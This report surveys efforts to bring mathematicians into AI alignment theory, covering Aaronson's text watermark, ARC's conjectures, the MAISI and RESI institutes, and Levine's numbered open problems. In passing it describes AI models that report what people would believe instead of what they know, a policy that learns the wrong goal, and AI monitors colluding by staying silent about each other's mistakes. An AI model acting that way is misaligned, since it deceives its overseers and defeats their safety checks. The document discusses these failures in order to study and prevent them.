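His best-known project at OpenAI was more practical. He designed a watermark for text, a hidden statistical signal that shows a language model wrote it. The model gives each possible next word i a probability pᵢ. A secret key and the preceding words together produce a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and these numbers look random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the word with the largest value of

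rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

This rule picks each word with exactly its original probability. If r is uniformly random, −ln r is exponentially distributed with rate 1, so −(ln r)/pᵢ is exponentially distributed with rate pᵢ. The program picks the word with the smallest value of −(ln r)/pᵢ. Each of several independent exponential variables is the smallest with probability proportional to its rate, so word i is chosen with probability pᵢ. A reader therefore notices nothing, but someone with the key can see that the chosen words tend to have high values of r. When two words are equally likely, the program picks the one with the larger r, which averages 2/3 instead of 1/2. Over 100 such choices, the difference is almost six standard deviations.

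Aaronson, an able theorist, gave OpenAI a neat piece of mathematics in his watermarking work, though it was not closely related to the alignment problem. A watermark can help people catch students and spammers who use AI-generated text, but it doesn't show which goals a model has learned.

Some people expected the main benefit to be the hire's influence on other people. In a forum discussion, *Scott Aaronson is joining OpenAI to work on AI safety*, one participant thought that a respected academic taking the job would make the subject more respectable to others, and pointed out that professors often bring their graduate students with them, as Aaronson later did.

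### The group in Austin

In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson announced a research group at his university, funded by Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the amount as $1.65 million over three years. Aaronson already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates. They would continue with subjects he had worked on at OpenAI, including neural network interpretability, hidden backdoors, and model behavior on unfamiliar inputs. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where alignment researchers could bring problems in theoretical computer science.

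One of these problems, from Eric Neyman of ARC, is how much the record of a network's training would help researchers explain how the trained network works, if they already have the network itself. The problem also includes whether a short digest of the record would help as much, since the full record can be far larger than the network.

We can state the question without mentioning networks. Let x be a string of n² bits representing the training data and all the random choices made in training. An efficient procedure f turns x into the trained model, f(x), which has only n bits. Some properties of the model depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only with x. Is there always a digest g(x), no longer than some fixed multiple of n bits, that we can compute efficiently from x and that makes those properties easy to compute?

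Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the mathematics of RSA encryption. Take two large primes p and q, and let N = pq. Fix a number b and let the "trained model" be

f(x) = bˣ mod N,

the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. The property we want is cˣ mod N, where c is some power of b, say c = bᵏ. This depends only on the model, because cˣ = (bˣ)ᵏ. If we don't know k, nobody has an efficient method for working it out from the model. If we have x, it is easy, since a computer can reach a huge power quickly by squaring repeatedly.

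A short digest does exist. Let φ = (p − 1)(q − 1). By Euler's theorem, c to the power φ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, if c shares no factor with N. We can therefore subtract φ from x repeatedly without changing cˣ mod N, so the digest is just the remainder of x after division by φ. With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33 and φ is 20. If x = 1003, the digest is 3. For b = 2 and c = 8, the model is 2³ = 8, and the property is 8³ = 512, which leaves remainder 17.

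But somebody has to compute the digest. Anyone who knows φ can find the primes, because p + q = N + 1 − φ and pq = N, which together give a quadratic equation. (In the example, 33 + 1 − 20 = 14 = 3 + 11.) Cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer can factor a large enough N in a reasonable time. So the digest is short and useful, but apparently nobody can compute it, even given all of x.

This is only a possible counterexample. Someone might find a different digest that doesn't require the factors, and a large quantum computer could find the factors. The function was also chosen to be difficult, and real training may produce easier cases. But if the counterexample holds, there can be no theorem guaranteeing a digest for every efficient procedure, and researchers will have to ask what is special about how engineers train networks. Until they know, it would be prudent to keep the training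 record.

Neyman knew which question mattered for alignment, and Aaronson could see where problems might arise. Neither the question nor the attempted answer requires machine learning. Work like this is a good use of a theorist who spends only part of the week on alignment, but someone like Neyman, who works on alignment full-time, has to supply the question.

Aaronson was still working on alignment more than two years after he joined OpenAI, so he counts as a lasting researcher. But when he took the leave, he called quantum computing his "main intellectual love in life". His students may spend more of their careers on alignment than he does.

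### The Alignment Research Center

ARC employs theorists permanently. Paul Christiano, one of the four people at MIRI's first workshop, leads ARC again after two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Rob Wiblin described ARC's research as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

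ARC has eight employees, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times report from late 2026. One of them, Mike Winer, was about to join the string theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in New Jersey when he began reading about a new chatbot in February 2023. He became convinced that everyone would soon have access to a mind much more powerful than his own. After several miserable months, he called a mental health counsellor and a childhood friend who worked at ARC. He gave up physics and moved to California in 2024.

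Winer is one of the clearest examples of a lasting recruit to theory. He had an established career path elsewhere and no alignment job before ARC, and he was still proving theorems there two years later. But he came through a childhood friend who already worked there, and an organisation can't reproduce that route by advertising.

ARC also meets theorists through its prizes, its stream at MATS and visits to its office. The MATS stream probably also helps ARC decide whom to hire, because its researchers learn more from watching a fellow work on ARC's problems for ten weeks than they would from an interview.

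The Times reporter watched one visit, by several mathematicians from UC Berkeley. Winer filled a whiteboard with equations and asked whether any of it made sense. Nobody answered, so he started again with the reason for the work. He put the chance that people lose control of powerful AI systems within five years at about 50 percent, the chance that most people die as a result at 22 percent, and the chance that ARC helps prevent it at 1 percent. He told them that even a 1 percent chance of saving humanity was probably far more important than anything else they could do.

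A visitor could accept that reasoning and still turn down the job. The 1 percent is Winer's guess about the whole organisation, and a ninth researcher would add only a fraction of it. The report also mentions professional forecasters who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. Reese Pathak, a postdoc in statistics, was more immediately worried about what academic life would look like in a few years. He was due to start a job that could become a permanent university post, but he had spent the previous few weeks reading hundreds of new results OpenAI had published, some on problems he had worked on himself.

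The mathematics behind Winer's equations starts from a simple idea: if a coin lands on the same side 1,000 times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason. ARC's conjecture about coincidences rests on this idea, and Aaronson has given a precise version. Take a network with random weights whose input is a string of 2n bits and whose output is n numbers. For any particular input, each output is negative with probability 1/2, so all n are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ possible inputs. On average, then,

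2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ

of them make every output negative. With n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ inputs. If we were given a network for which no input does this, it would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in the weights explained it.

Here, "all outputs negative" represents a catastrophe. A single bad input, which anyone can check, is enough to show that a network can cause one. Showing that no bad input exists seems to require trying all 2²ⁿ inputs. Christiano conjectures that every network with no bad inputs has a short, quick-to-check piece of evidence that distinguishes it from a random network with, say, 99 percent confidence.

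Aaronson likes the question but doubts the conjecture. He thinks a network could have the property for a completely inscrutable reason. He also thinks either answer would teach researchers something new about how far they can explain networks from the inside. The answer matters more to ARC, because its approach depends on such explanations existing.

Winer now uses AI for much of his working day. He asked ChatGPT to state one of his conjectures precisely, and it did so in 77 seconds. When he asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture, it first returned several pages of unfinished analysis. He told it to try harder, and it worked for more than two hours while he solved another problem and supervised eight AI agents. If this becomes normal, ARC will need people mainly to decide which conjectures are worth proving, and a record of difficult proofs will be a weaker guide to whom to hire.

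ARC's retention would be hard to compare with that of a large programme because, with eight employees, one departure changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The rate also depends heavily on when it is measured. In 2025, for example, Christiano was working on AI safety but had left theory for government, and in 2026 he was back.

### Jacob Tsimerman's announcement

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026, mainly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic and geometry. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he said after the ceremony that he would be starting a position at OpenAI. He would take leave from Toronto to work on AI safety.

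Tsimerman had been moving toward AI safety work for some time. In 2025 he co-wrote a taxonomy of "omnicidal" futures, in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. He told the Toronto Star that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he could do the most about it from inside a company that builds AI systems, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

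His expectations about mathematics also mattered. "I think AI will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years," he says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He had stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know what to do with one who was "not very AI motivated". He thought mathematicians could help explain how groups of AI agents behave and help prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. With so much at stake, he said, people need "a very high level of assurance". Ten days after the ceremony, he explained on the podcast TOE (2026) why he was temporarily leaving academia and why he was grieving over it.

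Reactions were mixed. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, wrote, "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager." The mathematician Peter Woit pointed out that mathematics has no bigger prize than the Fields Medal, so a competitive person might look for a new field, especially when AI is changing mathematics. He also noted that OpenAI can pay far more than a university. A commenter who knows Tsimerman a little thought he might need a change, and might be bored with the technicalities of AI safety in two years. John Baez, who attended one MIRI workshop in 2013, rejected the premise that mathematics is a competition AI can end. He sees mathematics as a way to understand deep patterns, and he thinks that if AI becomes better at that, mathematics will have moved on rather than died.

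Most of these comments are about Tsimerman's motives, which have little bearing on whether he will do good work. The prediction that he will get bored matters more, because it is about whether he will stay.

Ambrogioni's joke raises the harder question of why a safety team should hire a great problem solver if AI will soon solve problems better than any mathematician. One answer, Resolution's, is that the hard part is choosing definitions. Tsimerman has done some work of this kind. Peter Sarnak, who supervised his doctorate, calls him a theory builder as well as a problem solver. With two colleagues, Tsimerman developed a framework for showing that certain spaces have hidden algebraic structure. He also likes to take tools from one area and apply them in another where nobody has used them. Still, he was building on more than a century of agreed definitions in geometry, and alignment theory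 has nothing comparable.

People worried about AI risk had a different complaint, which was more about Tsimerman's colleagues than about him. The mathematician who began the discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought it would be much easier to persuade colleagues not to join AI companies than to turn them into alignment researchers. The mathematician saw Tsimerman as an exception who could warn the rest, and knew of no other academic mathematician, besides the two of them, who wrote about the danger. Another participant argued that as more people enter the field, the average newcomer understands the overall situation less and may do harm without realising it. Tsimerman had at least thought about how things might go wrong. On X he also welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for infrastructure that would let the United States pause or slow AI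 development.

His time at OpenAI was short, if it began at all. On 26 August, mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), a notice for a podcast interview, still described him as moving there. By 8 September he was scientific director of a new institute. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he had taken leave to work at OpenAI. But according to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, a German newspaper interview from November, he founded the institute instead of taking the post. Either way, the two moves were announced less than seven weeks apart, which is too little time to judge what a mathematician of his standing could achieve inside an AI company.

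### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

The new institute is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tsimerman founded it with Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley, who attended MIRI's three-week workshop in 2013 and later worked at MIRI. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million, and MAISI is looking for more funders.

MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027. They will learn from and work with the engineers and researchers who build the most advanced models. Jackson describes a broader intake of dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. The routine will resemble that of a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish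 safe superintelligence*.

Thirty professors working for four months would amount to ten years of full-time work, half of what all the active theory organisations in the 2025 count did in a year. However, the professors will spend much of the first semester learning, since Tsimerman wants to get participants "rapidly" up to speed on existing theories.

If each professor cost $150,000 a semester, including salary, housing and a share of the staff, 30 professors would cost $4.5 million a semester. The first grant would pay for only two semesters.

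Tsimerman argues for bringing in mathematicians because "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence" and mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" working on something when they don't know the answers. That is a fair description of mathematical research, but mathematicians usually know what would count as an answer, and in alignment they often won't. On 30 November he published a similar case for a wider audience, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), which called mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology precisely.

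A semester away suits the university calendar, and a professor can arrange it without resigning. It is also long enough to fail at one problem and start another, which MIRI's one-week workshops were not. But the professors will then return to their universities, so MAISI's lasting effect will depend on how many start their own groups, as Aaronson did. He needed $1.65 million and regular contact with alignment researchers to do it. If three of the 30 did so with the same funding, their groups would cost about $5 million, half of MAISI's first grant.

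MAISI has no affiliation with a company or university, but Tsimerman said it would work with OpenAI, other AI companies and safety organisations. Participants could then test ideas on models that outsiders rarely see, though the companies would decide what to show them. Some professors may receive job offers during their stay. If MAISI brought 30 strong mathematicians to the Bay Area each semester, it would probably lose some of them to better-paid work.

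Tsimerman also wants to publish quickly, through lecture notes and blogs as well as papers. He says MAISI is not interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped" if someone else solved the problem first. This policy may work best for the senior people MAISI is inviting, because a postdoc who has to apply for jobs the following autumn needs credit in a way that a tenured professor with a Fields Medal does not.

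### An institute founded by cryptographers

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hosted by the Edward Charles Foundation, also relies on established theorists. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, had already lectured at the Sydney programme and advised the Alignment Project. RESI plans a visitor programme and working groups, which should also keep it in touch with the leading AI companies. It had not yet chosen the groups' leaders or subjects. Its fundraising page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, lists two donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet.

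The founders want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secrecy. Codes used to be broken, patched and broken again. In the early 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali replaced the vague idea of a secure code with a test. An attacker chooses two messages, and the sender encrypts one of them at random. The code is secure if no efficient attacker can tell which message was encrypted with probability noticeably better than 1/2.

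The definition directly implies that public-key encryption has to involve chance, which is far from obvious if "secure" just means "hard to read". Anyone can encrypt a message in a public-key system, so if the same message always produced the same code, the attacker could encrypt both messages, compare the results with the sender's and be right every time.

RESI hopes to find definitions of AI safety that are as productive as those in cryptography, and plans to use AI systems to test definitions and check proofs from the start. But cryptographers had an advantage because everyone agrees on whether an attacker has guessed the right message, whereas people can disagree about whether an AI system's advice was harmful even after seeing the results. Cryptographers also rely on assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring, that experts have tried to break for decades. Assumptions about what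 a superintelligent system can't do would not have been tested this way.

Unlike MAISI, RESI has specifically promised to help junior researchers get credit for their work and advance their careers. That matters if RESI wants its visitors' students to stay in the field, since they will still need someone to hire them.

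## Published problems, prizes and written invitations

Publishing a well-stated problem costs almost nothing, whereas a semester's leave is expensive to fund and slow to arrange. A mathematician at any university can work on the problem without applying to anyone. Some organisers have added prize money. Since September 2026, mathematicians have also had a written invitation, accompanied by a public collection of problems.

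### Prizes

In early 2022 ARC held a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. In one example, a network predicts what a security camera in a diamond vault will show. If a thief replaces the diamond with a photograph, the camera image looks the same, but the network's internal state may reflect the theft. Engineers could train an extra component, called a reporter, to answer "Is the diamond there?" in cases where people can check. The reporter might learn to answer from what the network knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the same answers in every case that people can check, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them. ARC wanted a training method that reliably produces a reporter that honestly answers from what the network knows.

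A mathematician can understand this in ten minutes, but it isn't yet a mathematical problem, because nobody has defined what it means for a network to know something. Judges can reject a proposal by describing a situation in which it fails, but not finding one doesn't prove that the proposal works. The AI Alignment Awards faced a similar difficulty with questions about how to stop a system from learning the wrong goal and how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. Kosoy's prize was for work on her own agenda, where more of the terms are defined.

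Precisely stated problems can also attract solutions that may miss their original aim. An early forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, concerns a program that must decide whether to trust a successor. The post describes a program that accepts a successor only if it can prove the successor safe for K − 1 steps, and argues that the program itself is then safe for K steps. The writer immediately wondered whether this was "just a hack", since the original aim was trust without a time limit.

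A prize pays once, after the work is finished, so it suits people who already have a salary and some free time. A winner who wants to continue still needs a post or a grant. Kosoy's prize could lead to a job, which makes it a better way to recruit than money alone.

### A student in search of beautiful problems

In 2022 a graduate student in graph theory and computational complexity asked for help on an effective altruism forum, in the discussion *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*. The student thought AI safety was valuable, but could work only on mathematics they found elegant. They had taken a semester of machine learning and read about five safety papers, and none of it appealed to them. Kosoy's suggestions included logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. Others recommended learning theory, the mathematics of causation and ARC's question. The student found Kosoy's list promising,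 but didn't know enough learning theory to follow her agenda.

The student found the mathematics unfamiliar and also disliked working out how to turn a real-world problem into mathematics, which much of AI safety seemed to involve. They liked questions such as whether an algorithm with a certain running time exists. One participant replied that the field would gradually need fewer people to build theories and more to solve problems, and suggested checking back now and then. A category theorist had also looked for a connection with AI safety, without much success. But someone with a degree in pure mathematics had moved to interpretability and found that studying the inner workings of a trained network had a similar appeal.

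Another participant mentioned that Aaronson, too, had needed to be "nerd-sniped", or drawn in by an irresistible puzzle.

On 8 June 2022 a LessWrong user who linked to the student's discussion asked whether anyone had tried to persuade Terence Tao (another Fields Medal winner) or other top mathematicians to work on alignment. Anyone trying would first have needed an answer to the student's question, because famous mathematicians already have plenty of good problems and are at least as free as a student to ignore a dull one.

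### An invitation arranged by field

Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, arranged his invitation so that readers can turn straight to their own subject. Its four main sections cover logic and game theory, probability and causality, algebra, and analysis and geometry. In each, he explains why the subject matters for safety, presents at least one theorem and ends with at least one open problem. The problems are numbered MAIS-01 to MAIS-08, after the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository, a public collection that contains many more.

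| Problem | Question | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS-01 | How long are the proofs behind Löbian cooperation? | Two small programs and a weak proof system |
| MAIS-02 | How many observed choices reveal an agent's model of the world? | Models with two variables |
| MAIS-03 | When does a standard tool find the concepts a network really uses? | No first case given |
| MAIS-04 | How much accuracy must a network lose to keep its concepts separate? | One simple training penalty |
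| MAIS-05 | Which of several algebraic methods will a network learn for multiplying in a group? | Published tables of what networks learned |
| MAIS-06 | Do the geometrically simplest solutions always use a method people can read? | Addition modulo 5 with nine neurons |
| MAIS-07 | Does a version of the learning coefficient rise as the training error falls in stages? | A simulated training run |
| MAIS-08 | When does a network learn "move right" instead of "reach the coin"? | Networks two neurons wide |

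Levine distinguishes three stances that a mathematician can take towards AI. Artisanal mathematicians prove theorems themselves, for other people, and value the theorems for their beauty and the understanding they bring. Industrial mathematicians use AI to find and check proofs. Civic mathematicians choose problems because solving them might do good outside mathematics. One person can take all three stances, and Levine calls his own article civic in aim and industrial in method.

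Unlike an ordinary applied mathematician, a civic mathematician also asks whether solving a given engineering problem would benefit humanity at all. This appeal is gentler than the one Winer made when he told ARC's visitors how likely he thought everyone was to die. A reader can doubt all such estimates and still agree that some theorems deserve the effort more than others. But only the problems will win over a reader like the graduate student, who agreed from the start that the work was important.

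Levine refers readers to *Existential Risk from AI*, an exposition Xiaoyu He wrote for mathematicians, for an account of the danger itself. An essay can reach far more people than a conversation, but it may persuade a smaller share of them. The mathematician who had persuaded about 20 acquaintances in person sometimes had to be forceful to keep them from changing the subject to something more comfortable. Doing the same with ten times as many people, most of whom the mathematician barely knew, seemed burdensome and risky.

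### Concepts that share space

The section on algebra includes work by Tao. A layer of a language model may carry only a few thousand numbers, yet the model seems to represent millions of concepts. One hypothesis is that the model represents each concept as a direction, and that these directions can overlap because few concepts are active at once.

Levine illustrates this with five concepts represented by directions in a plane, which point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If one concept and its neighbour are both active, measuring the first gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The error is tolerable if it is rare, and spaces with more dimensions have room for far more directions that barely overlap.

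Compressed sensing, a theory that Tao helped to develop, explains how to recover the active concepts exactly. If at most s of m concepts are active at once, a random arrangement of directions almost certainly works in about

s log(m/s)

dimensions, times a constant. For a million concepts with ten active at once, the formula gives about 115.

The theory assumes that we know the directions, but in practice researchers have to infer both the directions and the active concepts from a trained network's internal numbers. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, looks for a set of directions that describes each state of the network using only a few at a time. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the tool may give them a single direction, because it can then describe the states using fewer directions at a time. The problem in MAIS-03 is to determine when this happens and when the tool finds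 the true directions. Somebody who knows compressed sensing could start on it without first deciding what a concept is, since the problem supplies a model.

### Counting the symbols in a proof

MAIS-01 is the best example of what an outsider needs from a problem. It concerns FairBot, an agent that cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that gives up after searching proofs of up to k symbols. The problem is to find how large k must be for two copies of this version to cooperate.

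The problem begins with Löb's theorem alone. Suppose we have a k-symbol proof of □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"). How long might the shortest proof of P be? We can get an upper bound by counting the symbols in the usual argument. Let ψ be the sentence "if ψ has a proof, then P".

1. Use the k-symbol proof and some standard steps to prove ψ. This takes about L = k + c symbols, where c depends on the length of P.
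2. Prove, inside the system, that ψ has a proof. To do this, go through the L-symbol proof and verify every line. Call the cost e(L).
3. Combine the two results to get P.

The total is about L + e(L), so it depends mostly on e(L), the length of the verification. Suppose k = 9,000 and c = 1,000, so that L = 10,000. Then P has a proof of at most about a million symbols if e(L) is 100L, or about 100 million if e(L) is L².

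The choice of notation also matters. The system treats a proof as a number, and a text of 10,000 symbols becomes a number with thousands of digits. Written in digits, that number fits on a few pages, but written as 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., it would not fit in the universe. Levine therefore tells solvers to fix a proof system and a way of encoding proofs before they start. He also asks for the length of the shortest proof, which is harder, because finding one proof doesn't show that there is no shorter one.

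A proof about the version of FairBot with limit k has to mention k, but writing k takes only as many symbols as it has digits. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the proof of cooperation needs a limit of at least 1,000 times the cube of the number of digits in k. At k = 99,999 the required limit is 125,000, so the programs don't find the proof. At k = 216,000 the required limit is exactly 216,000, so they find it, as they do for every larger k. The MAIS-01 problem is to find the real threshold in one particular system.

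A logician could start on the problem immediately, because its terms have exact meanings, it requires no machine learning, and a wrong answer can be shown to be wrong. As an easy first step, Levine suggests writing a program that searches for proofs in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two given agents cooperate.

### A puzzle about two opposite programs

No solution to MAIS-01 seems to have appeared yet, but other researchers have solved a published problem on the same subject. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed open questions about programs that read each other's code. One was what happens when DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), their name for the limited version of FairBot, meets CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

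Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found a short answer. They chose a proof system whose set of axioms stays the same when the labels "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so swapping the labels throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

Swapping the labels in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. It also turns the statement DupocBot tries to prove, "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", into the statement CupodBot tries to prove, "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". Since both programs have the same limit, either both find a proof or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So neither finds a proof, and DupocBot defects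 while CupodBot cooperates for every limit k.

The argument needs no deep theory, yet nobody had published it in four years, which suggests that few people had tried. The solvers had some connection to the field. Five of the six list an organisation called EuroSafeAI among their affiliations, and they present alignment as their reason for studying the subject. The published list gave them a problem to solve, but it may not have brought them into the field.

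Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their results in Lean, so that a computer could check every step, and refuted one of the examples in the 2022 paper. For some other pairs of programs, they could show only that the outcome depends on an open question about the length of proofs. Questions like MAIS-01 therefore matter within the theory.

### Whether the answers would make AI safer

According to Levine, an explicit bound would let engineers say how much searching two programs need to do before they can rely on each other to cooperate, rather than only that cooperation is possible. Engineers still couldn't do this for large neural networks.

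Duclaux and colleagues moved a little closer to real systems by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. In one version, a program cooperates if it is at least 80 percent confident that it faces the kind of program it would cooperate with. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), full cooperation was impossible at 0.47 but became possible at 0.48, where every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

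Many safety methods are at risk if AI systems cooperate with each other. For example, two systems that are supposed to report each other's mistakes may both do better by staying silent. The experiments suggest that designers should control what such systems can learn about each other, though the evidence comes from small programs in one game. A solution to MAIS-01 would show how many resources systems need to collude by means of proofs. That figure would be less useful if systems could collude with fewer resources in another way, such as by running each other's code.

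MAIS-08 is closer to a failure that researchers have already seen. It reduces the coin game to one dimension, and the task is to find the probability that a small network learns to move right instead of going to the coin. Levine notes that the answer is already known for linear policies, where the input representation determines which goal the agent learns.

For example, suppose a linear policy receives two numbers, one for the coin's direction and one that never changes. It multiplies each by a weight and moves right if the sum is positive. If the coin is always on the right in training, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the same input to the weights. After long training, the weights are therefore nearly proportional to that input, whatever their starting values.

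If we encode the coin's direction as 2 for right and −2 for left, and set the constant to 1, the weights become proportional to (2, 1). When we move the coin to the left, the sum is 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3, and the agent goes left, to the coin. If we instead encode the direction as 1 or −1 and set the constant to 2, the weights become proportional to (1, 2). The sum is then 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, and the agent goes right, away from the coin, even though it behaved identically to the first agent in training.

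Nobody knows the corresponding probability for networks with even two neurons in their hidden layer. A solution would still be far from predicting a language model's goals, but it would answer the right kind of question.

### AI systems that write and solve problems

Levine used AI models to write most of the repository. In July 2026 Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, produced about 200 pages of open problems overnight while he slept. He then had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, check whether each was really open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the basis of the master list.

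The check also found a human error. While examining what is now MAIS-01, the AI system Sol noticed a gap in a proof that Critch had published in a logic journal in 2019, and suggested a repair. Referees and readers had missed the gap for seven years. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions on 28 July.

"Plausibly relevant" is a low standard, though, and the best problems can be hard to find in a list that grows by hundreds of pages in a night. A newcomer with one free semester needs to know which five matter most. The eight problems in the article are more useful for this than the whole repository, because a mathematician chose them and explained their background.

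AI systems may also solve the problems first. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a set of open problems that its creators thought publicly available models could not solve. GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each problem, and none of its proposed solutions passed the checks. OpenAI then tried internal models and returned solutions to 21 problems, of which the creators accepted 10 as genuine. They then asked whether it is ethical to use AI to solve a large share of a field's open problems.

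A correct theorem is welcome in alignment whoever finds it, but a problem can no longer attract mathematicians once an AI system has solved it. The most precise problems make the best invitations, and they are also the easiest to give to an AI system. The other 11 proposals show why somebody must check the results. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains alongside the repository, contains Lean proofs of results relevant to safety and verdicts on submitted solutions. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is useful for understanding a real system.

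The Manifund funding proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* considers translating conjectures into Lean and later using large amounts of AI computing to solve them. It also concedes that theoretical AI safety currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than it needs people or machines to solve the conjectures. If so, publishing problems attracts people who can solve them, when the field has a greater need for people who can formulate them. Published problems could still help if solving one teaches a mathematician enough to formulate new definitions.

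### Whether a puzzle ever brought in someone who stayed

A participant in the forum discussion about worried mathematicians asked whether turning alignment problems into neat little puzzles had ever won over anyone who would otherwise have lost interest in the general arguments, or had at least produced useful work.

Publishing problems has produced useful work, including an answer to the question about DupocBot and CupodBot. Among the people who stayed in alignment, Aaronson comes closest to having been recruited by writing alone, but he had also talked with Leike before joining OpenAI. LaVictoire, who later worked at MIRI, started from a model posted on a forum, but in-person encouragement kept him going.

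In both cases, a puzzle interested a mathematician, and then someone met him and gave him a reason to continue. Someone who solves MAIS-01 alone may receive only a verdict from the Atlas. Levine ends his invitation with a list of courses, mentorship programmes, institutes and funders that the solver can contact, but it would probably work better if one of them contacted the solver first.

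## What has limited recruitment

Alignment theory is still small after more than a decade of recruiting, and people in the field give six explanations for this. Since 2025 the funding shortage has eased a great deal, and more mathematicians are probably willing to change field. Published problems have become easier to find, and answers have become a little easier to publish. Experienced mentors are still scarce, theorists may have less time left, and AI companies compete harder for the same people.

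### Problems that are not yet mathematical

Some theorists think the important part of the problem comes before the mathematics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, gives a bleak version of this view in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. He doubts that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". He says people rarely stay with an unresolved question for years while keeping its full size in mind and remaining ready to replace its foundations. He thinks that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades have produced would still come nowhere near a solution.

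Benson-Tilsen admits that he may be deluded. His claim is also hard to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell a newcomer who fails to grasp the real problem from one who understands it and rejects it.

Another participant gives a more concrete example, "counterlogicals", or statements about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Suppose an agent is a computer program that has access to its own code, and the code makes it cooperate. To judge whether cooperating is a good choice, the agent has to work out what would happen if it defected. But "this program defects" is false as a matter of arithmetic, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so "if I defect, I gain a million dollars" and "if I defect, I lose everything" are both true. The agent needs a rule that accepts one and rejects the other. A mathematician can prove that a proposed rule has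 a certain property, but somebody first has to decide which properties a good rule should have, and the participant thinks this requires progress in philosophy.

Others in the discussion replied with places to start, including Kosoy's agenda, ARIA's work, ARC and Resolution. Levine offered his collection of problems, which had gone online that day.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different problems. The question about the length of Löbian proofs and AISI's question about exponential time in debate are both exact, and in each case someone had already supplied the definitions. No list contains an equally exact question about what it means for a neural network to have a goal. The newer lists therefore address the complaint that mathematicians have nowhere to start, but not Benson-Tilsen's objection.

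Exact problems can even make things worse. In *What's next for the field of agent foundations* (Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, 2023), Ammann, then at PIBBSS, described seeing people become so absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" that they couldn't connect those puzzles to the risks from AI. Such a recruit would still count as a theorist in any survey of the field.

### Too few mentors and posts

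Matt MacDermott said in the same dialogue that alignment had many junior people who had read plenty about the subject but had no mentor. He gave no figures, but his account fits MATS's survey of its mentors, nearly all of whom said that another fellow would have slowed their own research. Alex Altair wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he had worked independently since the start of 2022, at roughly the stage of someone beginning a doctorate. An independent researcher has to arrange the supervision and several years of funding that a doctoral student normally has.

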